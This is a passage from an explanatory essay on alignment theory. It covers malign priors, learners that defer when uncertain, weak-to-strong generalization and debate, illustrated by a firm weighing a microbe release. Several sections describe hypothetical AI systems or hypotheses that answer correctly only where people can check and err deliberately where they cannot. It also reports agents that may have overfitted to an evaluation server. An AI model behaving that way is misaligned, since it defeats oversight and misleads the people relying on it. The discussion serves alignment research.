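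If the firm waits for the ecologist before it acts, it is safe, but then it doesn't need the prediction. A reasonable compromise is to ask the service about many decisions that can wait, compare its predictions with what the ecologist says, and act on a prediction without waiting only in an emergency. This protects well against ordinary errors, but not against hypotheses that can distinguish an emergency from a test.

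Taylor looked for ways to repair the method. One was to let the predictor take into account that it exists inside some universe, which would remove part of the malign hypotheses' advantage. But a distant civilisation could then build huge numbers of similar predictors and feed them the same data, so that a predictor with this data would probably be one of theirs. They could use real planets as "zoos" instead of simulations, which would make these predictors hard to dismiss as unreal. She also considered giving more weight to predictors whose users have more influence over the universe. But this would require knowing which parts of the universe matter before doing any induction, and both she and Christiano were pessimistic about it. She doubted that penalising slow programs would work either, because a fast program could reason about aliens in the abstract without simulating them.

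### Kosoy's proposal and Christiano's concession

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, suggested in the comments on Taylor's post that researchers split the problem in two. They would first give the true hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the malign ones by letting programs refer to the AI system's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. "The place in the universe where this code is running" would then be a short description, so the true hypothesis would no longer need many extra bits to specify whose observations it predicts.

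The system would then have to act sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis had substantial weight. Kosoy imagined a system that learns what to aim for by watching a human teacher. The system is confident about what the teacher will do when the true and malign hypotheses make the same prediction, and uncertain when their predictions differ. Whenever it sees what the teacher does after differing predictions, the malign hypothesis loses weight, so the predictions can't differ everywhere all the time. An attacker would probably wait until late to act, so Kosoy proposed that the system give little weight to times it is very uncertain about and pursue goals that make sense within the period it can predict. Taylor likened this to learners that decline to answer when they are unsure.

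The proposal tries to reduce the 30-bit disadvantage calculated above to nearly zero and then use the disagreement that remains between the hypotheses. At odds of a billion to one for the malign hypothesis, the system has almost no uncertainty to trigger caution, whereas at even odds it can detect the conflict and stop.

Kosoy later built a fuller theory on infra-Bayesianism, in which a learner can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one (AXRP podcast, episode 14, 2022). She claims that it removes the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage, though not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that it removes one of their advantages but doubted that this was enough, since the true hypothesis would have to come within about 30 bits of them before a confidence threshold could work. They did not settle the point, and Kosoy said she suspected that the agreement theorem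 was true but had no proof.

But Christiano did not think the original problem was urgent. In the same exchange with Wentworth, he wrote that the malignness of the prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises only when a predictor contains hypotheses much more intelligent than the people using it, which he thought they should avoid anyway. If your learning method finds and runs a reasoner far better than your own AI system, you are wasting resources that could have given you a system that reasons that well for you.

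Kosoy objected that the predictor would not have to run the attackers, because it could reason about what they would do, as a chess player reasons about an opponent. Christiano thought this was less of a problem, but still a bad way to learn about the world. His concession eases the worry about aliens in other universes more than the worry about decisions without feedback, because the calculation above doesn't depend on aliens and requires only a hypothesis that fits the record and goes wrong elsewhere.

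### How far feedback reaches

The dispute leads to a conditional view that holds whether or not malign hypotheses are common. Success on ordinary decisions carries over to a pivotal one only to the extent that people can find cases where the remaining hypotheses disagree, tell which answers are right, and train the system on those cases before a mistake becomes permanent. Where they can't, the system's answer depends on its inductive bias, and further success on ordinary decisions is no evidence that the bias is good.

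On this view, a system may still succeed where feedback runs out. If the true hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than its rival, the system will almost certainly be right. Feedback can also come from a sealed tank instead of releases of microbes into the sea, as long as every hypothesis with any real weight treats the two alike. Whether two cases count as the same kind depends on which distinctions the learner is able and inclined to make. A superintelligence could make almost any distinction that a person could, and it could surely tell which of its answers people can check.

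### What is left for neural networks

Neural networks lack the guarantee on which Wentworth relied, because they are not Solomonoff inductors. A Solomonoff inductor averages the predictions of every program. Training instead adjusts one large set of numbers, called weights, in small steps, and nobody has proved that the result does nearly as well as every computable predictor. Networks may also lack the hypotheses that worried Christiano, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each prediction and could not simulate a universe.

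Some computable methods come closer to the ideal. One commenter on Wyeth's post considered only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time, and noted that the same kind of limit on total loss holds relative to the programs in that set. Another replied that our universe takes far too long to simulate, so none of those programs would truly describe it. The best predictor among them might be an efficient learning program with habits, or even goals, of its own, and the limit on total loss would not rule that out.

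Taylor's post mentions that the problem may depend on whether a network reuses its weights. She thought convolutional networks, which use the same small set of weights at every position in an image, would share the problem if they were big enough to run something like the Game of Life. Christiano thought networks that don't reuse weights were probably benign. In those networks, each step of a computation needs its own weights, so a long computation no longer has a short description. Today's language models reuse their weights at every position in a text. This doesn't imply that they contain civilisations, but Christiano's reassurance doesn't cover them.

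Kosoy considers the danger more general. In her view, it requires a system that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations instead of the world as a whole, and reasons well enough to work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to produce. She thinks any powerful agent, including one built from neural networks, will prefer simple explanations. Another researcher replied that no argument about cosmology would persuade him to stab his family, and that a system with roughly human motives might be just as hard to persuade. Kosoy answered that people have done terrible things because they expected a god to reward them. There is currently no evidence that any trained network reasons this way.

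The argument about feedback doesn't depend on any of this. Training scores a network by its outputs, so two settings of the weights that agree on every training case get the same score, even if only one of them would approve the microbe. That setting doesn't have to contain an attacker. Which of the two training produces depends on the network's inductive bias, which includes the starting weights, the order of the examples and any built-in preference for small weights.

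This is less alarming than the original argument in one respect. A malign hypothesis errs on the decisions that matter most because somebody chose to make it err there. If a network has merely learned the wrong rule, its mistakes aren't aimed at important decisions, so some of them should turn up in small matters where engineers can see them. This is less reassuring if the network has goals of its own and can tell when people are unable to check its work, because it could then choose when to err, as an attacker would.

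However, the arithmetic doesn't carry over to neural networks. With Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis 20 bits longer than the truth has odds of one to a million, but nobody knows how to calculate the corresponding odds for a network. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano writes that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse, and he considers this an alignment problem. But a wrong prior doesn't necessarily favour releasing the microbe. Researchers have to train networks to find out which rules they learn when the training data fits more than one.

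## Whether caution can take the place of data

Several rules may fit a system's training data but give different answers in a new case. If the system can detect this, it doesn't need to know which rule is right, because it can ask someone or hold back. The engineering firm's system could handle the microbe this way without having learned anything about releases, as long as it recognized that it hadn't. Researchers have proved that this kind of caution works under certain assumptions, so whether it would work for a pivotal decision depends largely on whether those assumptions hold there.

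### When one mistake is permanent

Most learning methods that come with guarantees about actions rely on trial and error. Learning theorists judge them by regret, the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. In a good method, regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, the agent has to try nearly every action, including those that have looked bad so far.

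This fails if the world contains traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns a reward of 1 every time, and b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in takes b first with some probability p. Its chance of being trapped is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so it is at least half in one of the worlds, however much computing power the agent has. Kosoy adds that standard methods with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

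Theorists usually get around this by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. They can also judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap then counts as a success, because all its remaining options are equally bad. By that standard, the firm could ruin the fisheries and still get a perfect score for everything it did afterwards.

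Trial and error is good enough in what *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When distribution shift brings new kinds of cases, the system may do badly for a while, but continued training corrects it before it does much harm.

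Christiano's target is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a wrong valve costs the firm at most $1,000, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions the limit is $100 million, or $100 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it falls to $10 per decision. If one of the million decisions is the microbe, ρ might be a trillion dollars, and the limit becomes $100 quadrillion, which is no use to anyone.

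Nobody has proved this limit for neural networks, though Christiano expects something like it to hold. The limit also requires a good way to score each decision, and AI systems that can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. He warns that even then, a situation could get worse in thousands of tiny steps that people don't understand. A later comment on his post says the low-stakes problem is essentially solved. That seems premature for decisions like the firm's trade-off between noise and cheap pumping stations, where people disagree about how to score the answers. Christiano calls the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and wrote that he did not quite know how to formulate it.

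### Learning to say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework for learners that recognise the limits of what they have learned. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes a version in which the learner keeps a list of all the rules that are still plausible. If all the rules give the same answer, the learner gives that answer; otherwise, it outputs "I don't know" and a person supplies the answer.

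Suppose the firm has eight coatings for seawater pipes and knows that exactly one of them causes corrosion. There are eight candidate rules, each marking a different coating as the unsafe one. Coating 8 is the one that causes corrosion, and every answer the learner receives is correct. When someone asks whether coating 1 is safe, seven rules give yes and one gives no, so the learner answers "I don't know". An engineer tells it that coating 1 is safe, which eliminates the rule that gave no. The same happens with coatings 2 to 7. After seven "I don't know" answers, one rule is left, and the learner correctly rejects coating 8 without anyone having tried it.

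With eight rules, the learner says "I don't know" at most seven times. Each time, at least two of the remaining rules disagree, so learning the right answer eliminates at least one. The learner never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the correct rule is always among them. These guarantees don't require new cases to resemble old ones, so they hold even if an adversary chooses the questions.

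The drawback is the number of questions the learner might have to ask, which could reach 999,999,999 with a billion rules. A learner that always went with the majority of the remaining rules would make at most 29 mistakes, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of those rules. For pipes, 29 mistakes would be much better than a billion questions. If one of the mistakes could be the microbe, it would be worth asking more questions, but probably not a billion. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists.

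The guarantee also depends on the correct rule being on the list. Suppose coatings 3 and 8 both cause corrosion, so all eight rules are wrong. The learner asks about coatings 1, 2 and 3. When it hears that coating 3 is bad, it eliminates every rule except the one under which only coating 3 causes corrosion. It then approves coating 8 without asking.

In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied learners whose best rule is only approximately right and found that learning could be substantially slower, even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the rules are linear.

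A longer list of candidate rules is more likely to include the true one, but a list of every possible rule is useless. A cautious learner that started with all 256 ways of sorting eight objects into two groups would need a label for every object, because even after seven labels, two of them would still fit and would disagree about the eighth. Caution therefore needs an inductive bias as much as prediction does, because without one every new case is equally unfamiliar.

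### Handing decisions to an advisor

Kosoy studied agents that, unlike learners that only answer questions, face the consequences of their actions. In her delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches.

She assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a list of N hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is correct. She also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor only takes safe ones. If not,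 the agent delegates to the advisor.

Kosoy proves limits on the agent's loss and the number of times it delegates. If the planning horizon (roughly, how many decisions ahead the agent cares about) becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on average loss falls by a factor of ten, while the limit on delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent can also do much better than its advisor, who might choose almost at random among safe actions.

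The main problem is how quickly the horizon must grow with N, the number of hypotheses. To keep the same worst-case limit on loss, it has to grow slightly faster than N^6, so doubling N requires a horizon more than 64 times as long. For a billion hypotheses, N^6 is 10^54. There is also a small chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which nothing protects it from traps.

### An agent that assumes the worst

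*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses. Its agent can start with every world-model in a class as broad as the one behind Solomonoff induction, which makes it easy to accept that the true model is included. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

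Pessimism makes use of the fact that no amount of data can rule out a bad hypothesis that fits every observation so far. Suppose a fishery has never collapsed. A false model of the world could make the same predictions as the true one until a collapse, then predict zero reward forever. As long as the fishery survives, no data can favour the true model over the false one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will keep the false model among those it considers and expect no reward from any plan that causes a collapse.

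If w is the weight the agent first gave to the false copy, the probability that it never becomes the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w.

If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. The agent's designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, although it must not be too hard to compute whether it has happened. The mentor has to avoid causing the disaster but doesn't have to recognise dangerous plans.

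Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. In one of their examples where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and one half, while the agent learns to favour the larger.

However, the method requires far too much computation for all but very simple models, and the theorems do not give a time by which the agent will match its mentor. The agent is also as reluctant to cause an unprecedented good event as a bad one. With β at 0.99999999, it would avoid any new event whose false copy started with a weight of about one in a million, possibly including the first vaccine for a disease. It would leave the decision about releasing the microbe to its mentor, whether or not the release was a good idea.

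### Asking when a case looks unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity between cases instead of calculations over hypotheses. They assume that a mentor's action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk being at most a constant, L, times the distance between the cases. Whenever the agent asks for help, it learns what the mentor would do, but it never finds out how risky its own choices were.

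The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions faces near-certain catastrophe as the number of decisions grows. Suppose L is 1 and the firm makes a million decisions spread evenly over a line of length 1, cut into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two options is completely safe, and a coin toss decides which. A wrong choice has, on average, a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times can learn about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, leaving it roughly a 1-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which its mentor would have avoided with certainty.

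The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a set simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The agent can then follow an ordinary learning method, asking for help unless the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar past case. Mistakes are rare because of the learning method, and asking for help keeps them small. As runs get longer, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls toward zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help.

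That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with traps. In 2025, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues showed that it could in worlds with infinitely many states. Kosoy's results cover only finitely many states, but outside a laboratory an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

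The cost depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. Over T decisions, the limit on the number of questions grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, this allows questions on about 3% of a million decisions when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. An ocean takes far more than a hundred numbers to describe. The agent might still become self-sufficient after enough decisions, but the firm would ask people about nearly everything for a very long time.

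### Recognising an unfamiliar case

These agents need a good measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The spots probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure should treat them as very different. The agent needs to know only how far the current case is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, not the whole measure, but Plaut and colleagues admit that even this is far from trivial.

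For example, the network that learned to measure brightness instead of recognizing tanks would not flag a photograph of a tank in bright sunshine as unusual. People want a system that detects, from the original photographs, that both "tank" and "cloudy day" fit the labels. It could then request a label for a photograph of a tank on a sunny day. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of building such a system inductive ambiguity identification.

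The tank story is probably untrue. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a "legend", and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened. In the version that Taylor and colleagues repeat, the network was supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, not tanks from trees. They also report a more credible anecdote, which they heard first-hand from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, about a classifier in his own laboratory. It identified bugs on microscope slides very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between bugs because the laboratory had prepared their slides on different days.

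Some methods can partly take the place of data. A classifier that tracks its uncertainty about how much brightness matters will give an uncertain answer about a sunny tank, but only if someone has included brightness among its variables. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at about the rate the user chooses, such as 95%. This guarantee requires that the order of the cases carries no information, which is false if the firm's decisions gradually become more ambitious. Even if the guarantee held, the microbe could be among the 5% of cases in which the set leaves out the right answer.

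Evidence about real networks is much more limited than the theory. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues called neural networks notoriously overconfident, though they also reported progress in estimating a network's uncertainty. Those networks were so different from today's large language models that this is weak evidence of how well current models detect unfamiliar cases. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues don't show this either, because they assume a working detector.

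Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they entered one. These agents needed less practice and fewer interventions than agents trained with earlier methods. But "irreversible" here meant the agent couldn't recover alone, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. Someone can pick the object up again, and the agent can learn from the accident.

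Even a good detector would have trouble with rare decisions. Suppose it flags 99% of pivotal decisions and only 1% of ordinary ones, and the firm makes one pivotal decision in a million. For every pivotal decision it catches, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff who have approved thousands of harmless decisions about valves may well approve releasing the microbe. The firm could reduce the load by sending people only the unfamiliar decisions that also can't be undone, since it is often much easier to tell that a release is permanent than whether it is wise.

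A trained network might also recognise that a case is unfamiliar and go ahead anyway. The agents in these theorems ask for help because their algorithm makes them. A network learns from examples when to ask, so it can fail to ask in a new situation.

### When nobody can answer, or waiting does harm

All three approaches to acting in the world need a person who can be trusted. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't protect against a disaster that its mentor causes. Plaut and colleagues promise only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no safe mentor exists for it.

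Caution therefore works best when the training data contains no similar cases but people know the answer, as with the bacterial culture order that had lost its sterilisation step. The system only has to flag the order as unusual and show it to an engineer. In the microbe case, a marine ecologist can recommend against the release, which keeps the ocean as it is, but may be unable to tell whether the release would do more good than harm. If no human can judge that, asking people more questions won't help.

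A longer list of hypotheses may also include malign ones, but these are less dangerous to a learner that answers only when all its hypotheses agree. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, a malign one can make the learner ask for help more often but can't make it give a wrong answer. When the learner doesn't answer, someone still has to make the decision.

Holding back is safe only if the decision can wait, and it can't wait once a rival's microbe has leaked. Cohen and Hutter's agent might then find that every option, including doing nothing, has a worst case of zero, and defer to a mentor who has only a few hours to think. Similarly, a self-driving car that hands over control at motorway speed gives its driver only a few seconds to react.

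If a superintelligence deferred to its mentors on every decision that was both unfamiliar and permanent, those decisions would be no better than the mentors could make them, though it could still gather evidence and explain the options. That limit is probably worth accepting while pivotal decisions are rare and can wait.

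## Whether judgement learned on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

A superintelligence would be far more useful if its judgement about the microbe were still good where the marine ecologist's was no longer reliable. But developers can't train it directly on questions that nobody can answer, so they have to train it on questions they can check and hope that it judges the others equally well.

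Researchers can test this hope on a small scale by training a model on unreliable answers, or only on easy questions, and then scoring it with correct answers they held back.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models in place of people and large ones in place of a superintelligence. They worked with GPT-4 and smaller models from the same family. Newer models are more capable, but researchers still use this experimental design.

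The team first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect teaching. They called that copy's score the ceiling. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

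PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the perfectly taught copy 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

A student can beat its teacher if it already understands the task. Someone who knows birds well could notice a few finches in a beginner's list of warblers and still work out that it was meant to be a list of warblers. The list only has to show her which of the categories she already knows he had in mind. But if the beginner has listed every small green bird, she may conclude that he meant to list small green birds.

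Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, though by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, about ethics, common sense and other subjects, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when their teachers were close to them in size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Students did worst as reward models, predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of these tasks, predicting people's preferences is the most like the firm's question about noise and cheap pumping stations.

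Simple changes to the training helped with some tasks. One was an added term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another was to train a middle-sized model first and let it teach a larger one. This helped in chess but brought only small gains on language questions and none on people's preferences.

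The main risk is that the student learns to copy its teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, it would copy all of them and PGR would be zero. When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the examples. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points on language questions, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that moment, so nobody could do the same for questions whose answers are unknown.

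### What the experiment could not copy

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. One is that their student models had no special practice at predicting what their teacher, a small language model, would say. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. A superintelligence that learned from human text would probably be very good at predicting people. If developers trained it on ecologists' answers, it might learn to give the answer an ecologist would give, even when it could give a more accurate one.

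The other problem is that people had already written about most of the tasks. The large models had probably been trained on simple science questions much like the ones in the test, so the labels only had to draw out what they had already learned. No one has written down the things a superintelligence would know and people don't. To test whether weak labels can also draw out unwritten knowledge, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, which is encouraging, but people can easily check what is in a picture.

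*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. Its mathematical model assumes that the student learned the relevant concepts before the teacher was involved. The firm's system may well know more about cold-water bacteria than its engineers do, in which case poor labels could be enough. They would help much less if the system had never learned what determines whether the fisheries survive.

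Other theoretical work shows how much depends on the teacher's errors. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model that starts with one bias and trains on labels with another does not settle on the right answer, however much data it gets. Similarly, if one kitchen scale reads two grams too heavy and another one gram too heavy, any average of their readings is too heavy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a little more hope, proving that, under certain assumptions, a student that predicts numbers or probabilities beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But it also concludes that the teacher has to be good at the task and estimate realistically how often it is right. People can't easily find out how often they are right on questions that nobody can check.

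### Better scores in 2026

Later methods score much higher. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the teacher's labels are reliable and trains the student only on those. On factual questions, maths problems and chess puzzles, these students did about as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for a method. Two human researchers at Anthropic had spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reports that the agents could consult an evaluation server and, in its headline, that the results then "vanished in production". The server presumably scored their attempts against correct answers. If so, the agents had feedback that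 is unavailable for uncheckable questions, and some of their success may have come from fitting the method to that one test.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason with very few examples, with rewards that were sometimes wrong, or with rewards that were only a stand-in for correctness. Models that soon earned nearly the maximum reward had mostly memorised, while those whose reward climbed slowly also improved on new problems. Developers can track reward without an answer key, so a fast climb may warn them that a model is memorising. However, Rahman and colleagues needed an answer key to discover the pattern, and it may not hold where there isn't one.

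### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can train an AI on good answers to easy questions instead of poor answers to hard ones. The firm's engineers know what the last microbe did to a pond, though they may not know what one will do to an ocean.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Training on easy questions produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. It could even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and people make more mistakes when labelling them. But people could reliably answer every question in the study. Some of the hard questions might also have been in the models' earlier training data, so the models could have memorised the answers.

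The study found signs that the benefit shrinks when the test questions are much harder than the training ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using a statistical method that rates a question by which models get it right. Training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions, and this held for models of every size. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Training on easy questions prepares a model well for slightly harder questions but much less well for very hard ones.

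A new question can differ from earlier ones in kind as well as in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems, and nearly every training method improved their results on larger ones. The models had more trouble when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different representation. The microbe is harder than a valve and also poses a different sort of problem, so success on ever harder valves would be a poor guide to it.

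*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train on easy questions, and methods that try to find out what a model believes without any labels, under conditions closer to real use. In some tests, another feature stood out more than the truth did, as it might if the false statements sounded more confident, and all the methods did worse. Some questions had no answer the model could know, and the methods were often overconfident on questions about right and wrong. Such failures could go unnoticed in real use because there would be no correct answers to check against.

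### Why developers would have to predict the transfer

Researchers could score each of these experiments because the answers were known. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ask what developers can do when they don't have the answers. They focus on AI agents that do alignment research and help assess whether the next AI system is safe, but their argument about training also applies to other uncheckable work.

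The true task is the job that people want done, and the training proxy is an easier job that developers train the system on instead. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that is good at the proxy may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, or only how they behave in those tests. Developers chose the proxy because they couldn't score the system on the true task, so they can only predict whether its skill will carry over.

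Human ratings don't solve this, because people's judgement is consistently wrong on some tasks. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they would presumably have given high marks to an AI system that agreed. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on approval favours mistakes that reviewers don't notice. They also don't accept today's models' good writing as evidence that judgement carries over from checkable questions, because developers could train for good writing directly. People recognise a good essay when they read it, even though it is hard to say exactly what makes it good.

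Developers can collect evidence that helps them predict whether judgement will carry over, even if they can't be certain. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can judge and other people can't, or on research that was finished after the model's training data ended. If a skill carried over in 19 of 20 such trials, it would be reasonable to expect it to carry over in another trial of the same sort. But somebody could check the answers in all twenty trials, and nobody can in the real case, so the trials would be little evidence about a system that, like a malign hypothesis, is right only when people can check its answers. Transfer can also take odd forms. For example, training a model on one narrow task can change its character in others.

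Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the ordinary shift from training to use, because developers can keep training a system on new cases that come up. That is reasonable for valves, but with a single irreversible release, the new data would come too late.

They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how generalisation works to predict it reliably or find better ways to judge answers that are currently too hard for people to evaluate. Debate is an example of the second approach.

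### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person decides which one won, and the winner gets the reward. The person doesn't have to know the answer, as long as lies are harder to defend than the truth.

Suppose one system claims that the microbe will die out at sea. It has to support this with two smaller claims that together imply it, for example that the microbe can't divide below 10°C and that currents will carry all of it into colder water. Its opponent picks the one it thinks is false, the first system has to support that one with two still smaller claims, and so on. After ten rounds the full argument could contain 2^10 = 1,024 small claims, but the judge has to examine only the one that the opponent's choices led to, which might be a single reading from one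 tank.

If the original claim is false, at least one of the two claims beneath it must also be false, and so on at every later step. An opponent who can always spot the false one will therefore lead the judge to a small claim that is plainly wrong. A system that expects this does best to make true claims from the start, so a person could reward correct answers to questions far too hard for her to answer herself.

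The opponent has to be able to find the false step. A system might offer an argument so long and tangled that its opponent is sure it contains a mistake but can't say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Two copies of the same system may also share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, raise two further problems. The first is that some of the small claims will still call for judgement. Experts might disagree about how much we can learn about the open sea from a sealed tank as much as they disagree about the release. Splitting up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of hard research questions.

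The second concerns how the parts fit together. In a strict proof, one false step invalidates the argument. The case for releasing the microbe would instead rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and accepts five findings, each three times as likely if the microbe will die out as if it won't. If the findings are independent, the odds that it will die out rise to 3^5 = 243 to one. If all five rely on the same tank, they may be worth little more than a single finding, which would put the odds at about three to one. The judge could therefore assess every finding correctly and still badly misjudge whether the microbe will die out. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing forms of debate don't have a good way to handle this.

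### Letting people judge the assumptions

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) gives people a different job. They supply the inductive bias that would otherwise come from the neural network.

If there were only a few past cases, a person could study them all and make the new predictions herself. If there were many new questions, she could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to imitate her on the rest. She would make the risky step from old cases to new ones, while the network would work on the same kind of question it had trained on, which is a task networks do well.

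The difficult situation is the one in which there are too many past cases for anybody to read. Christiano's solution is a text, Z, which contains a few pages of background assumptions. The method works like this:

1. The system proposes a text Z.
2. People judge how plausible Z is in itself. This gives a number, Prior(Z).
3. People take Z as true and predict the answers to individual past questions, one at a time. A network, f, learns to imitate these predictions.
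4. The system looks for the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum covers every past question x and its known answer y.
5. The network predicts what people would say about the new questions if they took the winning Z as true.

People's first impressions of a text count, but enough evidence can overturn them. Suppose one text claims that bacteria of a certain family stop dividing in cold water. Another makes the same claim but adds an exception for every seventh tank, which people consider 1,000 times less plausible. People give each actual result a probability of 78% using the first text and 80% using the second. After 100 results, the second text has fitted the data about 13 times better, which is far too little to make up for its implausibility. After 300 results, it has fitted the data about 2,000 times better, which is enough.

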